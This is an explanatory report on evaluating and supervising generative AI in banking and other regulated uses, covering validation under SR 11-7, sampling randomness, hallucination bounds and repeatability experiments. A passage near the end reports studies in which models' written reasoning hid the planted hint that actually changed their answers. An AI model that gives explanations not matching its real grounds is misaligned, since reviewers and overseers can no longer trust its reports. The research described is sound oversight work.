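# Evaluating and supervising generative AI outputs in finance, human resources and other regulated business uses

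## What validation meant for predictive models, and what generative models change

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text or other content in response to an open-ended instruction. Banks, lenders and employers use these models to summarise complaints, draft credit memos (the written case for making a loan), answer customers and handle job applications. Evaluating the outputs means measuring how often and how they go wrong, while supervising them means deciding who checks them, when, and with what power to stop them.

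Financial firms have relied for decades on predictive models, which map fixed inputs to a number or a category, such as a borrower's probability of default. Banks list, test, approve and monitor these models under a set of rules called model risk management. The central step is validation, which is an independent check, before and during use, that a model works as intended for a stated purpose. Much of the difficulty with generative models starts at this step, because the existing checks depend on properties of a model's output that a paragraph of text does not have.

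### Validating a scorecard

A credit scorecard awards points for a few facts about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose a lender gives 210 points for no missed payments in two years, 180 for using less than 30% of the available card limit, 120 for no recent applications for credit and 90 for five years with one employer. An applicant who meets all four conditions scores 600. On this lender's scale, 600 means a 2% chance of default within a year, and each 20-point drop roughly doubles that chance. The same four facts always produce the same score, and a year later the lender knows whether the borrower defaulted.

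In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, described how to check predictive models in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. The guidance divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 revision, published under the same title, keeps all three but leaves generative models out of its scope.

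To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design. She asks why the scorecard uses these four facts and not others, and whether the past borrowers whose records were used to set the points resemble the people applying now. She can read and question every line of the scorecard. She can also change one input slightly, say card use from 29% to 31%, and watch the score. If a small change produces a surprisingly large jump, the model may be unstable.

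Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. Its best-known form is backtesting, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, over a time span that matches the forecast. Suppose a lender expects 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers who all scored 600. By chance alone, the count would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95 out of 100 such groups, so the validator would need to explain a count of 260.

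She can also start from the 260 observed defaults. They give a default rate of 2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3% to 2.9%, which excludes the forecast of 2%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* cases, a common approximation is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This formula assumes that borrowers default independently of one another. In a recession many default together, so the interval should be wider.

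After approving a model, lenders continue to monitor whether the mix of applicants has changed, whether the data feeds still deliver what they should, and how often loan officers overrule the score. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently beat the model, as a sign that the model needs rework. They also called for a review of each model at least once a year. The 2026 revision sets no minimum and lets the frequency vary by model.

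All of this depends on the scorecard having a short list of inputs and a single number as output, and on being able to check that number later against what happened.

### How a language model produces text

Most generative models in these business uses are large language models. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete, with no step that checks whether a sentence is true.

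Suppose a summary has reached the words "The customer is unhappy about the", and the model gives "fee" a probability of 60%, "delay" 30% and "tone" 10%. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Close to zero, the most likely token is chosen practically every time. One different token early on can change the rest of the summary, because every later probability depends on it.

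The prompt is the text given to the model, including the instructions and any material it should work on. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches for documents that look relevant and adds them to the prompt as the basis for the answer. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo give the example of a chatbot that retrieves and summarises outside research for credit memos. Such a system can fail because the search fetches the wrong passage or because the model misstates the right one.

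### The same three checks on a complaint summary

Summarising a complaint is the simpler case, because the source is already in the prompt. It is also an ordinary use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe models that summarise transcripts of phone calls to show what is bothering customers. *AI-led Business Transformation*, The Data Lab's notice for a webinar with a speaker from the British bank NatWest, mentions case summarisation in a large retail complaints operation. The Straits Times' *AI simplifies OCBC employees’ customer service tasks, increases productivity* (2026) reports that a service manager at the Singaporean bank OCBC, who used to spend much of her time reviewing trends in customer feedback, now saves around 20 hours a month with AI tools.

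A customer writes a 600-word letter to her bank, complaining that it charged her a $35 late fee although she paid on time, and that two phone calls did not resolve the problem. Near the end she mentions that her husband died in March and that she is struggling with the accounts. A decent summary could lead with either the fee or the bereavement. The summary "Customer disputes a late fee" is accurate but omits her husband's death, the fact the complaints handler most needs. A summary reporting that she paid late contains a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or that the source does not support.

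The tool barely fits the 2011 definition of a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed inputs based on expert judgement, but only where the output is quantitative, and a summary is not quantitative. In a footnote, they added that banks should also put more qualitative approaches through a rigorous control process. So the tool needs checking whether or not it counts as a model, and the three parts are the obvious place to start.

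**Conceptual soundness** becomes much harder to assess for the model itself. The bank typically rents the model from a vendor that does not disclose its training data in any useful detail, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of data on that scale. In 2011, the regulators told banks using closed vendor products to ask for evidence of how the vendor built the product and for information about the data, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models where the code was hidden. They wrote that advice with products like purchased scorecards in mind, for which a bank can at least list the inputs.

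A validator can still examine the bank's own work: the choice of model, the wording of the prompt, the temperature, and whether a long letter fits within the amount of text the model accepts. She can also ask whether the bank needs a generative model at all. Software that copies out the most important sentences of a letter cannot invent a late payment, although it can leave out the bereavement. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want banks to test such simpler methods before they accept the added complexity of a generative model.

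Validators can also still test how a model responds to small changes in its inputs, but the test is more awkward with generative models. They can swap in synonyms or add spelling mistakes and check that the summary keeps its meaning. But text has no natural measure of how small a change is. Deleting the word "not" from "I did not pay late" is a tiny edit that should reverse the summary's meaning, so someone has to decide for each edit whether the output should have changed.

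**Outcomes analysis** is the hardest part of validation to apply to generative models, because no later event shows whether a summary was right. If the customer complains again, the cause could equally be a rude phone call or a refund that never arrived. Comparing the output with an employee's summary does not solve the problem, since two competent employees would write different summaries. The bank therefore has to judge the summary's quality instead of checking it against an outcome. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose judging summaries on completeness, hallucination and fluency, as part of a longer test plan.

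Once people have made those judgements, the statistics used for predictive models partly work again. If reviewers read 400 summaries and find serious errors in 40, the error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. That interval accounts for chance in which 400 letters were sampled, but not for disagreement between reviewers. If a second reviewer counts the missing bereavement as serious and the first did not, the 40 might become 60.

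Running a generative model again may not confirm an earlier result. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want the bank to record every sampling setting, including those of the random number generator, and, where outputs can't be repeated exactly, to measure how much their meaning varies. They add that the test and live systems may give different outputs for the same prompt and settings.

Narrowing the task makes part of it easier to test. If the bank asks the model only for the amount in dispute, the date and the type of account, each answer is right or wrong, and a validator can test the tool much as she would test a scorecard. But the bank then loses the part of the summary that would have mentioned the bereavement.

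A bank cannot always backtest a model. The covering letter to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) addresses such limits where they result from missing data or market prices. It calls for senior management to pay more attention to the model's limitations and to consider adjusting the output, restricting the model's use, relying on other models or adding other controls. These fallback measures become the normal practice for AI-generated complaint summaries, which cannot be backtested.

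**Ongoing monitoring** carries over to generative models better than the other parts of validation. A bank can log every prompt and output, control changes to the prompt, and sample summaries each month. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest also tracking users' feedback, failed attempts to generate an answer, and whether incoming queries still resemble those the bank tested. Monitoring is harder than before in two ways. First, the vendor may change the model without telling the bank, which then doesn't know to revalidate it. Second, staff edits resemble the old overrides but are harder to interpret, because a handler may rewrite a good summary for style or leave a false one alone because she didn't check it against the letter. A low edit rate is therefore as consistent with inattentive staff as with a good tool.

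A general language model can also do many jobs, such as drafting memos and answering questions about the bank's holiday policy, whereas a scorecard for car loans does only one. *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (Saha, Rani and Shukla, 2025) collects examples ranging from customer chatbots at the State Bank of India to the summarising of regulatory documents at Citigroup. Good results on complaints are poor evidence that a model will handle credit memos well, because the sources are longer and the numbers matter more. It makes more sense to validate the model together with its prompt, settings and documents for one purpose, and to repeat the validation for each new purpose. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose that banks lock the software to the approved task. Even with separate approvals, a fault in the underlying model can affect every tool built on it at once.

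### Regulated uses, and people in or on the loop

A use is regulated when a law or a supervisor imposes duties on the firm's decision or communication, whatever software it uses. In the United States, for instance, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, a broker must keep its communications with investors fair and balanced, and an employer must not reject applicants because of their race or sex.

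The level of risk therefore depends more on how a model is used than on how sophisticated it is. In a framework for its bank examiners, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple rule-based program with permission to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a complaint summary that helps a manager spot trends needs less checking than one that determines whether a customer gets her $35 back.

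Firms usually handle the remaining uncertainty through human oversight, in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or correct each output before it takes effect. For example, the handler reads the summary and fixes it if necessary before acting on it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can intervene but does not approve each output, like a team leader who follows error reports on thousands of summaries and can switch the tool off. The second arrangement requires more than monitoring. The OCC's framework also calls for "authority and practical ability to intervene", according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

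Having a human in the loop is probably safer for a single decision, but the check takes up the time the complaint tool is meant to save. The tool is there to spare the handler 600 words of reading, and she has to read them to notice that the summary left out the husband's death. A bank therefore can't count both the full time saving and the full benefit of the human check.

### What kinds of evidence there are

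Researchers and firms have no later outcome to compare generative outputs against, so they use other evidence, including experiments and records from live systems. Experiments let them change one thing at a time, usually on simplified tasks. Records from live systems involve real customers and staff, but many things change at once and nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed.

| Kind of evidence | Question it bears on |
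|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same task | Does the same letter get the same summary twice? |
| Tests with known answers | How often is the output right where experts have already agreed on the answer? |
| Comparisons of LLM judges (language models that grade other models' outputs) with human experts | Can cheap automated grades stand in for expensive human ones? |
| Trials of hallucination detectors | Can software flag the one unsupported sentence in a given summary? |
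| Red teaming (a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail) and failure-rate statistics | What is the worst the system can produce, and how many tests would it take to come across a rare failure? |
| Paired-application audits, which change only a protected trait or a signal of it | Would the same applicant have fared differently with another name? |
| Experiments on human reviewers | Do people catch the errors that the firm relies on them to catch? |
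| Deployed systems, pilots and incident reports | What goes wrong in practice, among the failures that somebody noticed? |
| Supervisors' documents and surveys of firms | What do supervisors ask for, and what do firms report doing? |

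## Why the outputs are hard to predict and to explain

For several unrelated reasons, a language model's output can surprise the people who rely on it. One reason is randomness, which a bank can reduce or, with some effort, eliminate. The others would remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same input.

### Random draws

Before each draw, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. For a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ, at temperature *T*, the probability is

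*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a summary of the widow's letter has reached the words "The customer says she paid", and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: "on" (as in "on time"), "late" and "twice".

| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 5 | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| late | 3 | 11.7% | 1.8% |
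| twice | 1 | 1.6% | 0.03% |

Halving the temperature doubles every gap between scores. The gap between "on" and "late" is 2 at the higher temperature and 4 at the lower one, so "on" goes from e² ≈ 7 times as likely as "late" to e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. Over 10,000 such letters, the summaries would wrongly report a late payment about 1,170 times at the higher temperature and 180 times at the lower one.

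Lowering the temperature only helps if the right word has the highest score. Many letters about late fees presumably come from customers who did pay late. If that pattern gave "late" the score of 5, a temperature near zero would produce the error almost every time.

A 100-word summary takes roughly 130 draws. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at each draw, only about 27% of summaries would use the most likely token every time. Engineers can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers. They can also set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the token with the highest score. In theory, the same letter should then always get the same summary.

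### Different answers at temperature zero

In practice it often doesn't, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and stores 1,230. Adding another 4 leaves the stored total at 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and stores 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals, depending on the order.

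A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and on a shared server the order of addition can depend on how many other people are using it. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can do a whole sum for one request, but when it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. A bank that submits the same letter at noon and at three in the morning can therefore get very slightly different scores because the batch size has changed.

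This usually does no harm, because a token whose probability shifts from 86.7% to 86.6% is still the most likely one. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that point on.

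Thinking Machines Lab tested how often such splits occur by giving the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites this test as background to its own measurements of variation on financial tasks. The test used one prompt and one model, so 80 is not a general rate. Different wording also does not imply an error, since both birthplaces are correct.

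Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of four small models in 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. That model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so its outputs have more chances to diverge. The small size of the test probably also explains part of the spread, because the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point on a set of 500 problems.

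The two groups disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to which parallel computation finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation but rejects it, because the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same processor, gave exactly the same result each time. It argues that the computation is deterministic for a given batch, but that the batch varies. This also fits the measurements of Yuan and colleagues, who changed batch size among other things.

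The better diagnosis led Thinking Machines Lab to rewrite the relevant software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds instead of 26. Yuan and colleagues removed nearly all the variation by computing with more digits. Both fixes require control of the server, so a bank that rents its model depends on the vendor to offer one.

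### Inputs and outputs without a fixed list

The scorecard described earlier has four yes-or-no questions, so there are only 16 possible combinations of answers, and a validator can test them all in an afternoon. Complaint letters vary too much for a validator to test every version. If a customer could word each of 20 sentences in just two ways, there would be 1,048,576 possible versions of her letter, and checking one summary a minute, day and night, would take about two years.

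Staff also add variation because, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, users of a free-text tool can phrase the same task in many ways, and performance varies with the phrasing. They describe software that groups documents by similarity of meaning, so that the validator can sample test cases from every group. The test set is then more likely to include letters about lost cards and mortgage arrears as well as disputed fees. The method helps much less with letters that combine a fee dispute with a bereavement if the archive contains few of them.

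Small changes in wording can change the output because every word in the letter affects every later score. In the softmax example, a rephrasing that moved slightly more than one point from "on" to "late" would reverse their order. Nobody can tell from reading the letter which rephrasings would do that.

The outputs are just as open-ended. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions, where each answer is one letter and it is easy to see whether two runs agree. When two runs produce different summaries, somebody has to read both and decide whether the difference matters.

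### Why models state falsehoods

Hallucination has a partly separate cause, which would operate even if the training text contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for a simplified setting. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch. They assume that each training document contains at most one such fact, that all these facts are true, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

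They also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in real text. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting that text well.

Take birthdays. A calibrated model must leave some probability for birthdays that were not in its training text, since further text would contain new ones. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much: about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20%, roughly 20% of birthdays in further text would be new. But the model has no means of telling which unseen birthday is right, and for each person 364 dates out of 365 are wrong. Almost all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, the exact bound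 is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training text is large.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They compare writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text and half are random errors. A statement counts as valid if the language model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

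error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, *E* is the smallest number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration. For birthdays, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364. If the model sorts 10% of statements wrongly and *δ* is 1%, it must write falsehoods at least 18% of the time.

The proof covers two kinds of error in sorting statements as valid or invalid. The first is rating a false statement as valid. By construction, the model writes such statements often enough that errors in writing are at least double these errors in sorting. The second is rating a true statement as invalid. Such statements make up some share of real text, and statements rated invalid must make up about the same share of a calibrated model's output. Because very few statements rated invalid are true, most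 of that output is false.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that the original framework of this theory defines a "fact" narrowly, as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true.

The bound also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Book and article titles usually appear many times in training text, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent titles, yet models have often done so. A more likely cause is that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

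None of this applies to the complaint summary, which is the more important limit for a bank. The late payment that the model made up contradicts a letter in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala say there is no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, because software that could check each claim against the source could filter them out. Retrieval helps for the same reason. It turns a question about what the model remembers into one about what a document contains. The theorems don't settle whether detectors are good enough to do this filtering in practice.

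Even without a source, the theorems do not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial counterexample, a program that looks up a fixed set of answers, does sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, and abstaining so readily makes it less useful. As *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes, a system that abstains on everything is never wrong, so the important measure is how many questions a system can still answer.

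According to Kalai and colleagues, models abstain less than they should because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing cannot lower the score. If a wrong answer instead loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds *t*. For *t* = 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

In the journal article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same group (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues) tested how much the scoring matters. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. In one condition, the model answered twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy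 would have rejected the change, though a lender that has to defend each statement to a customer would probably accept it.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained to maximise accuracy still scores better by guessing. So a bank that wants its chatbot to say "I don't know" when asked about an obscure fee has to reward that answer in its own tests.

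### Average quality and specific abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that developers can forecast a model's average loss before training begins but can't forecast its specific abilities in the same way. Average loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token over a large body of text. It falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Specific abilities can improve much less evenly. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80%.

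This suddenness comes partly from how people score the tasks. Suppose a summary is acceptable only if it gets ten facts right, and the model gets each one right independently. If its accuracy per fact rises from 80% to 95%, the share of acceptable summaries jumps from 11% to 60%. Better metrics make progress look smoother, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that they don't remove all the irregularity.

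How predictably models improve as they grow depends on the task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, results were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse as models grew. Jumps are especially hard to forecast because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, performance looks the same at every model size before the jump.

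*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, end up with the same abilities, even when nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. A bank can rarely use this pattern, because it doesn't know what data the vendor used. Later training also makes abilities harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which such training brought out latent abilities, so that models built with similar computing power differed widely. A vendor's announcement that its new model is better on average is therefore weak evidence that it is better at spotting a bereavement in a letter about fees.

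### Changes on the vendor's side

Vendors can complicate monitoring by changing a model without notice. They may retrain it under the same name, edit its hidden instructions or move it to different hardware. Faults can also change the outputs unannounced. Khatchadourian and Franco recount that in September 2025 Anthropic reported random anomalies in the output of its model Claude, caused by an error in the sampling software that took effect only at certain batch sizes. Customers would have seen worse answers from a model that, as far as they knew, had not changed.

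The bank can rerun a fixed set of letters every week, but ordinary variation makes the results hard to interpret. One changed summary doesn't show that the model has changed if summaries already differ at temperature zero. Error rates are more informative, but they require large samples. If the true error rate is 10%, the rates in two separate samples of 400 letters can differ by 4 percentage points by chance, so an unannounced update that raised the true rate to 12% would probably go unnoticed.

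### Explaining an output

With a scorecard, a lender can see exactly how each fact about an applicant affected her score. If she scores 510 instead of 600 because she recently changed jobs, the lender can tell her that the job change lowered her score by 90 points. For more complicated predictive models, validators use feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. One common method, Shapley values, calculates how much adding an input changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

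This method relies on a fixed list of inputs, a single number to divide among them, and a sensible way to leave an input out. Four facts give 16 combinations. A 600-word letter has about 800 tokens, which give 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations, so the software can only sample them. Most of the sampled texts would be gibberish, with words missing at random, and the model's response to them may not reveal much about how it treats real letters. A word like "not" also has an effect only through the words around it.

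The length of the output also makes it hard to explain. An attribution method can explain why the model gave the token "late" a probability of 11.7%, but a summary of 130 tokens requires 130 such explanations, and there is no standard way to combine them into a reason for the whole summary. Omissions are even harder to explain. If the summary leaves out the husband's death, it contains no token for that fact whose probability the validator could trace back to the letter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty to the lack of structure in inputs and outputs, along with the billions of parameters.

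The methods work better where the bank has narrowed the task. If the model only assigns each complaint to a category, there is one probability to explain. For longer text, a validator can change one thing in the complaint at a time, such as deleting the sentence about the late payment fee or moving the mention of a bereavement to the first line. She can then run each version several times to separate the effect of the change from chance variation.

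When a model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation is more generated text, and nothing in the process forces it to match whatever produced the answer. Reasoning that the model writes before answering, however, becomes part of the input for the answer and can affect it. In tests by Kalai and colleagues for their 2025 paper, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the letters first, correctly found one.

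The reasoning a model writes out can affect its answer and still leave out what decided it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models' answers shifted towards "(A)", and their explanations gave other reasons without mentioning the pattern.

Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better, but not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. The stated reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but the method is still useful because it compares the stated reason with a cause the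 researchers planted.

A model's explanation of its recommendation may be fluent and still not contain the real reasons. This matters most where the law requires reasons, as it does when a US lender refuses credit. A reviewer can still use the explanation to check facts. If it mentions two missed payments, she can look for them in the file, but finding them does not show that the model based its recommendation on them.

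### What remains in a deterministic system

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives engineering remedies for the causes of the randomness. A fixed seed makes the draws repeatable, and servers whose results don't depend on the batch prevent the numerical differences. A bank that used both, on its own hardware and with a frozen version of the model, could reproduce a bad summary months later and test whether a new prompt fixes it.

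*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output altogether. Validators have at least one practical reason to sympathise, because a single fixed answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise barely changes probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Differences between repeated summaries can therefore show a reviewer where the model was nearly undecided.

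Even a deterministic tool can behave in unforeseen ways, because it will receive letters that nobody tested and may respond unexpectedly to an unfamiliar phrase. It can also make the same error every time. If it leaves the husband's death out of the widow's summary once, it will do so in all of 1,000 repeat runs, and it would still score perfectly on a test that measured only consistency.

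## Experiments that repeat the same task

The easiest experiment on a generative model is to give it the same input many times and compare the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, so a bank can start with letters it already has. Random sampling and rounding differences on shared servers make some variation likely. The amount of variation found depends heavily on what the tester counts as a difference.

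### Ways to measure agreement

The strictest measure is the share of outputs that match character for character. Normalised edit distance is more gradual. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one output into another, divided by the length of the longer output. It ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when every character has to change.

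Khatchadourian and Franco define factual drift as a changed citation or a number that changes by more than 5%, so changes in wording alone don't count. Decision agreement compares only the final verdict, such as whether to refund a fee.

Suppose that a complaints tool first answers "Refund the $35 fee." The table compares three possible second answers with it.

| Second answer | Identical? | Normalised edit distance | Factual drift? | Same decision? |
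|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the $85 fee. | No | 1/19 = 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Retain the $35 fee. | No | 4/19 = 21% | No | No |
| Give back the $35 fee. | No | 8/22 = 36% | No | Yes |

Edit distance is largest for the harmless rewording and smallest for the answer that would cost the bank an extra $50. Factual drift catches the wrong amount but misses the answer that reverses the decision, while decision agreement does the opposite. A claim that a tool is "95% consistent" therefore means little unless the tester specifies what she compared.

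How often all runs agree also depends on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a model that returns one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, but eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time. A vendor that reports this figure can therefore raise it by doing fewer runs.

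### The IBM experiments

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, ran five models on three financial tasks in 2025. The models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase using retrieved passages. They also wrote short client updates with a fixed disclaimer, and turned requests such as "Compute total amount across all transactions" into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero. In most of the model names, the number is the parameter count in billions.

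| Model | Questions on annual reports | Client updates | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models are suitable for all regulated tasks. They label the largest model "non-compliant" and attribute its inconsistency to the architecture of models that size. These conclusions go well beyond what the experiment can support.

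Sixteen runs give only imprecise estimates. The 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B is 2 runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36.0%. Even a perfect 16 out of 16 has an interval that reaches down to 80.6%, so the small models could give a different answer as often as one time in five. The gap between them and GPT-OSS-120B is still far too large to be chance. The gap between their 100% and Llama's 75% could be chance, because a difference that large would turn up about one time in ten if two models were equally consistent.

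The explanation by size is weaker still. Only one model of the largest size was tested, GPT-OSS-120B, and it differed from the others in more than size. For example, it writes out reasoning before it answers, which gives its outputs more places to diverge. Thinking Machines Lab made a model about twice as large fully repeatable, so size does not rule out consistency. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged the same material five times at temperature zero. Small models were slightly more consistent in that test too, but agreement was at least 95.5% for every model. That test compared verdicts, while the IBM test compared whole texts.

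Exact matching may overstate the variation, because it also counts differences in wording. At temperature 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers to the questions on annual reports in only 56% of runs. The share of runs with a changed number or citation ranged from zero to 37.5%, depending on the set-up. In set-ups where it was zero, the answers differed only in wording.

Khatchadourian and Franco justify exact matching by saying that regulators demand proof that repeated runs give identical outputs. This is doubtful, because the documents they cite call for things like consistent and traceable decisions and proper documentation, and a bank can make the same decision twice in different words. An examiner who wants to know what the bank told a customer last March also needs the stored message, not a new run that happens to match it. Repeatability has practical uses, but those don't show that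 the law requires it.

All five models are also old by now, and the usual remedy, setting the temperature, is not always available for newer ones. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that users cannot set it in GPT-5-mini.

### Consistent decisions on different or wrong grounds

Khatchadourian has since made narrower claims and used newer models. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that can call software tools and choose their own next step. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the most common decision for the case. The full sequence of tool calls, including the inputs the agent gave each tool, matched in only 52% for GPT-5.6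 Terra and 45% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Some of that variation is trivial, since the measure counts a reworded note to a colleague as a different call, but some isn't. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the record of earlier fixes with slightly different terms on each of three runs. One search found nothing, and the other two found an entry on 50 similar cases. It escalated the problem to a person every time. A tester who compared only the decisions would have seen perfect agreement and missed that one of them rested on less evidence.

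Agreement also does not show that a decision is right, as Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge about their own measurements. Khatchadourian later tested this with two automated gates that allow a banking assistant's actions, block them or send them for review. One gate was a general language model, and the other was a cheaper model that could only pick a verdict from a fixed list. Each gate judged 108 situations three times, and Khatchadourian compared the verdicts with written rules.

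| | General language model | Fixed-list model |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with its own most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
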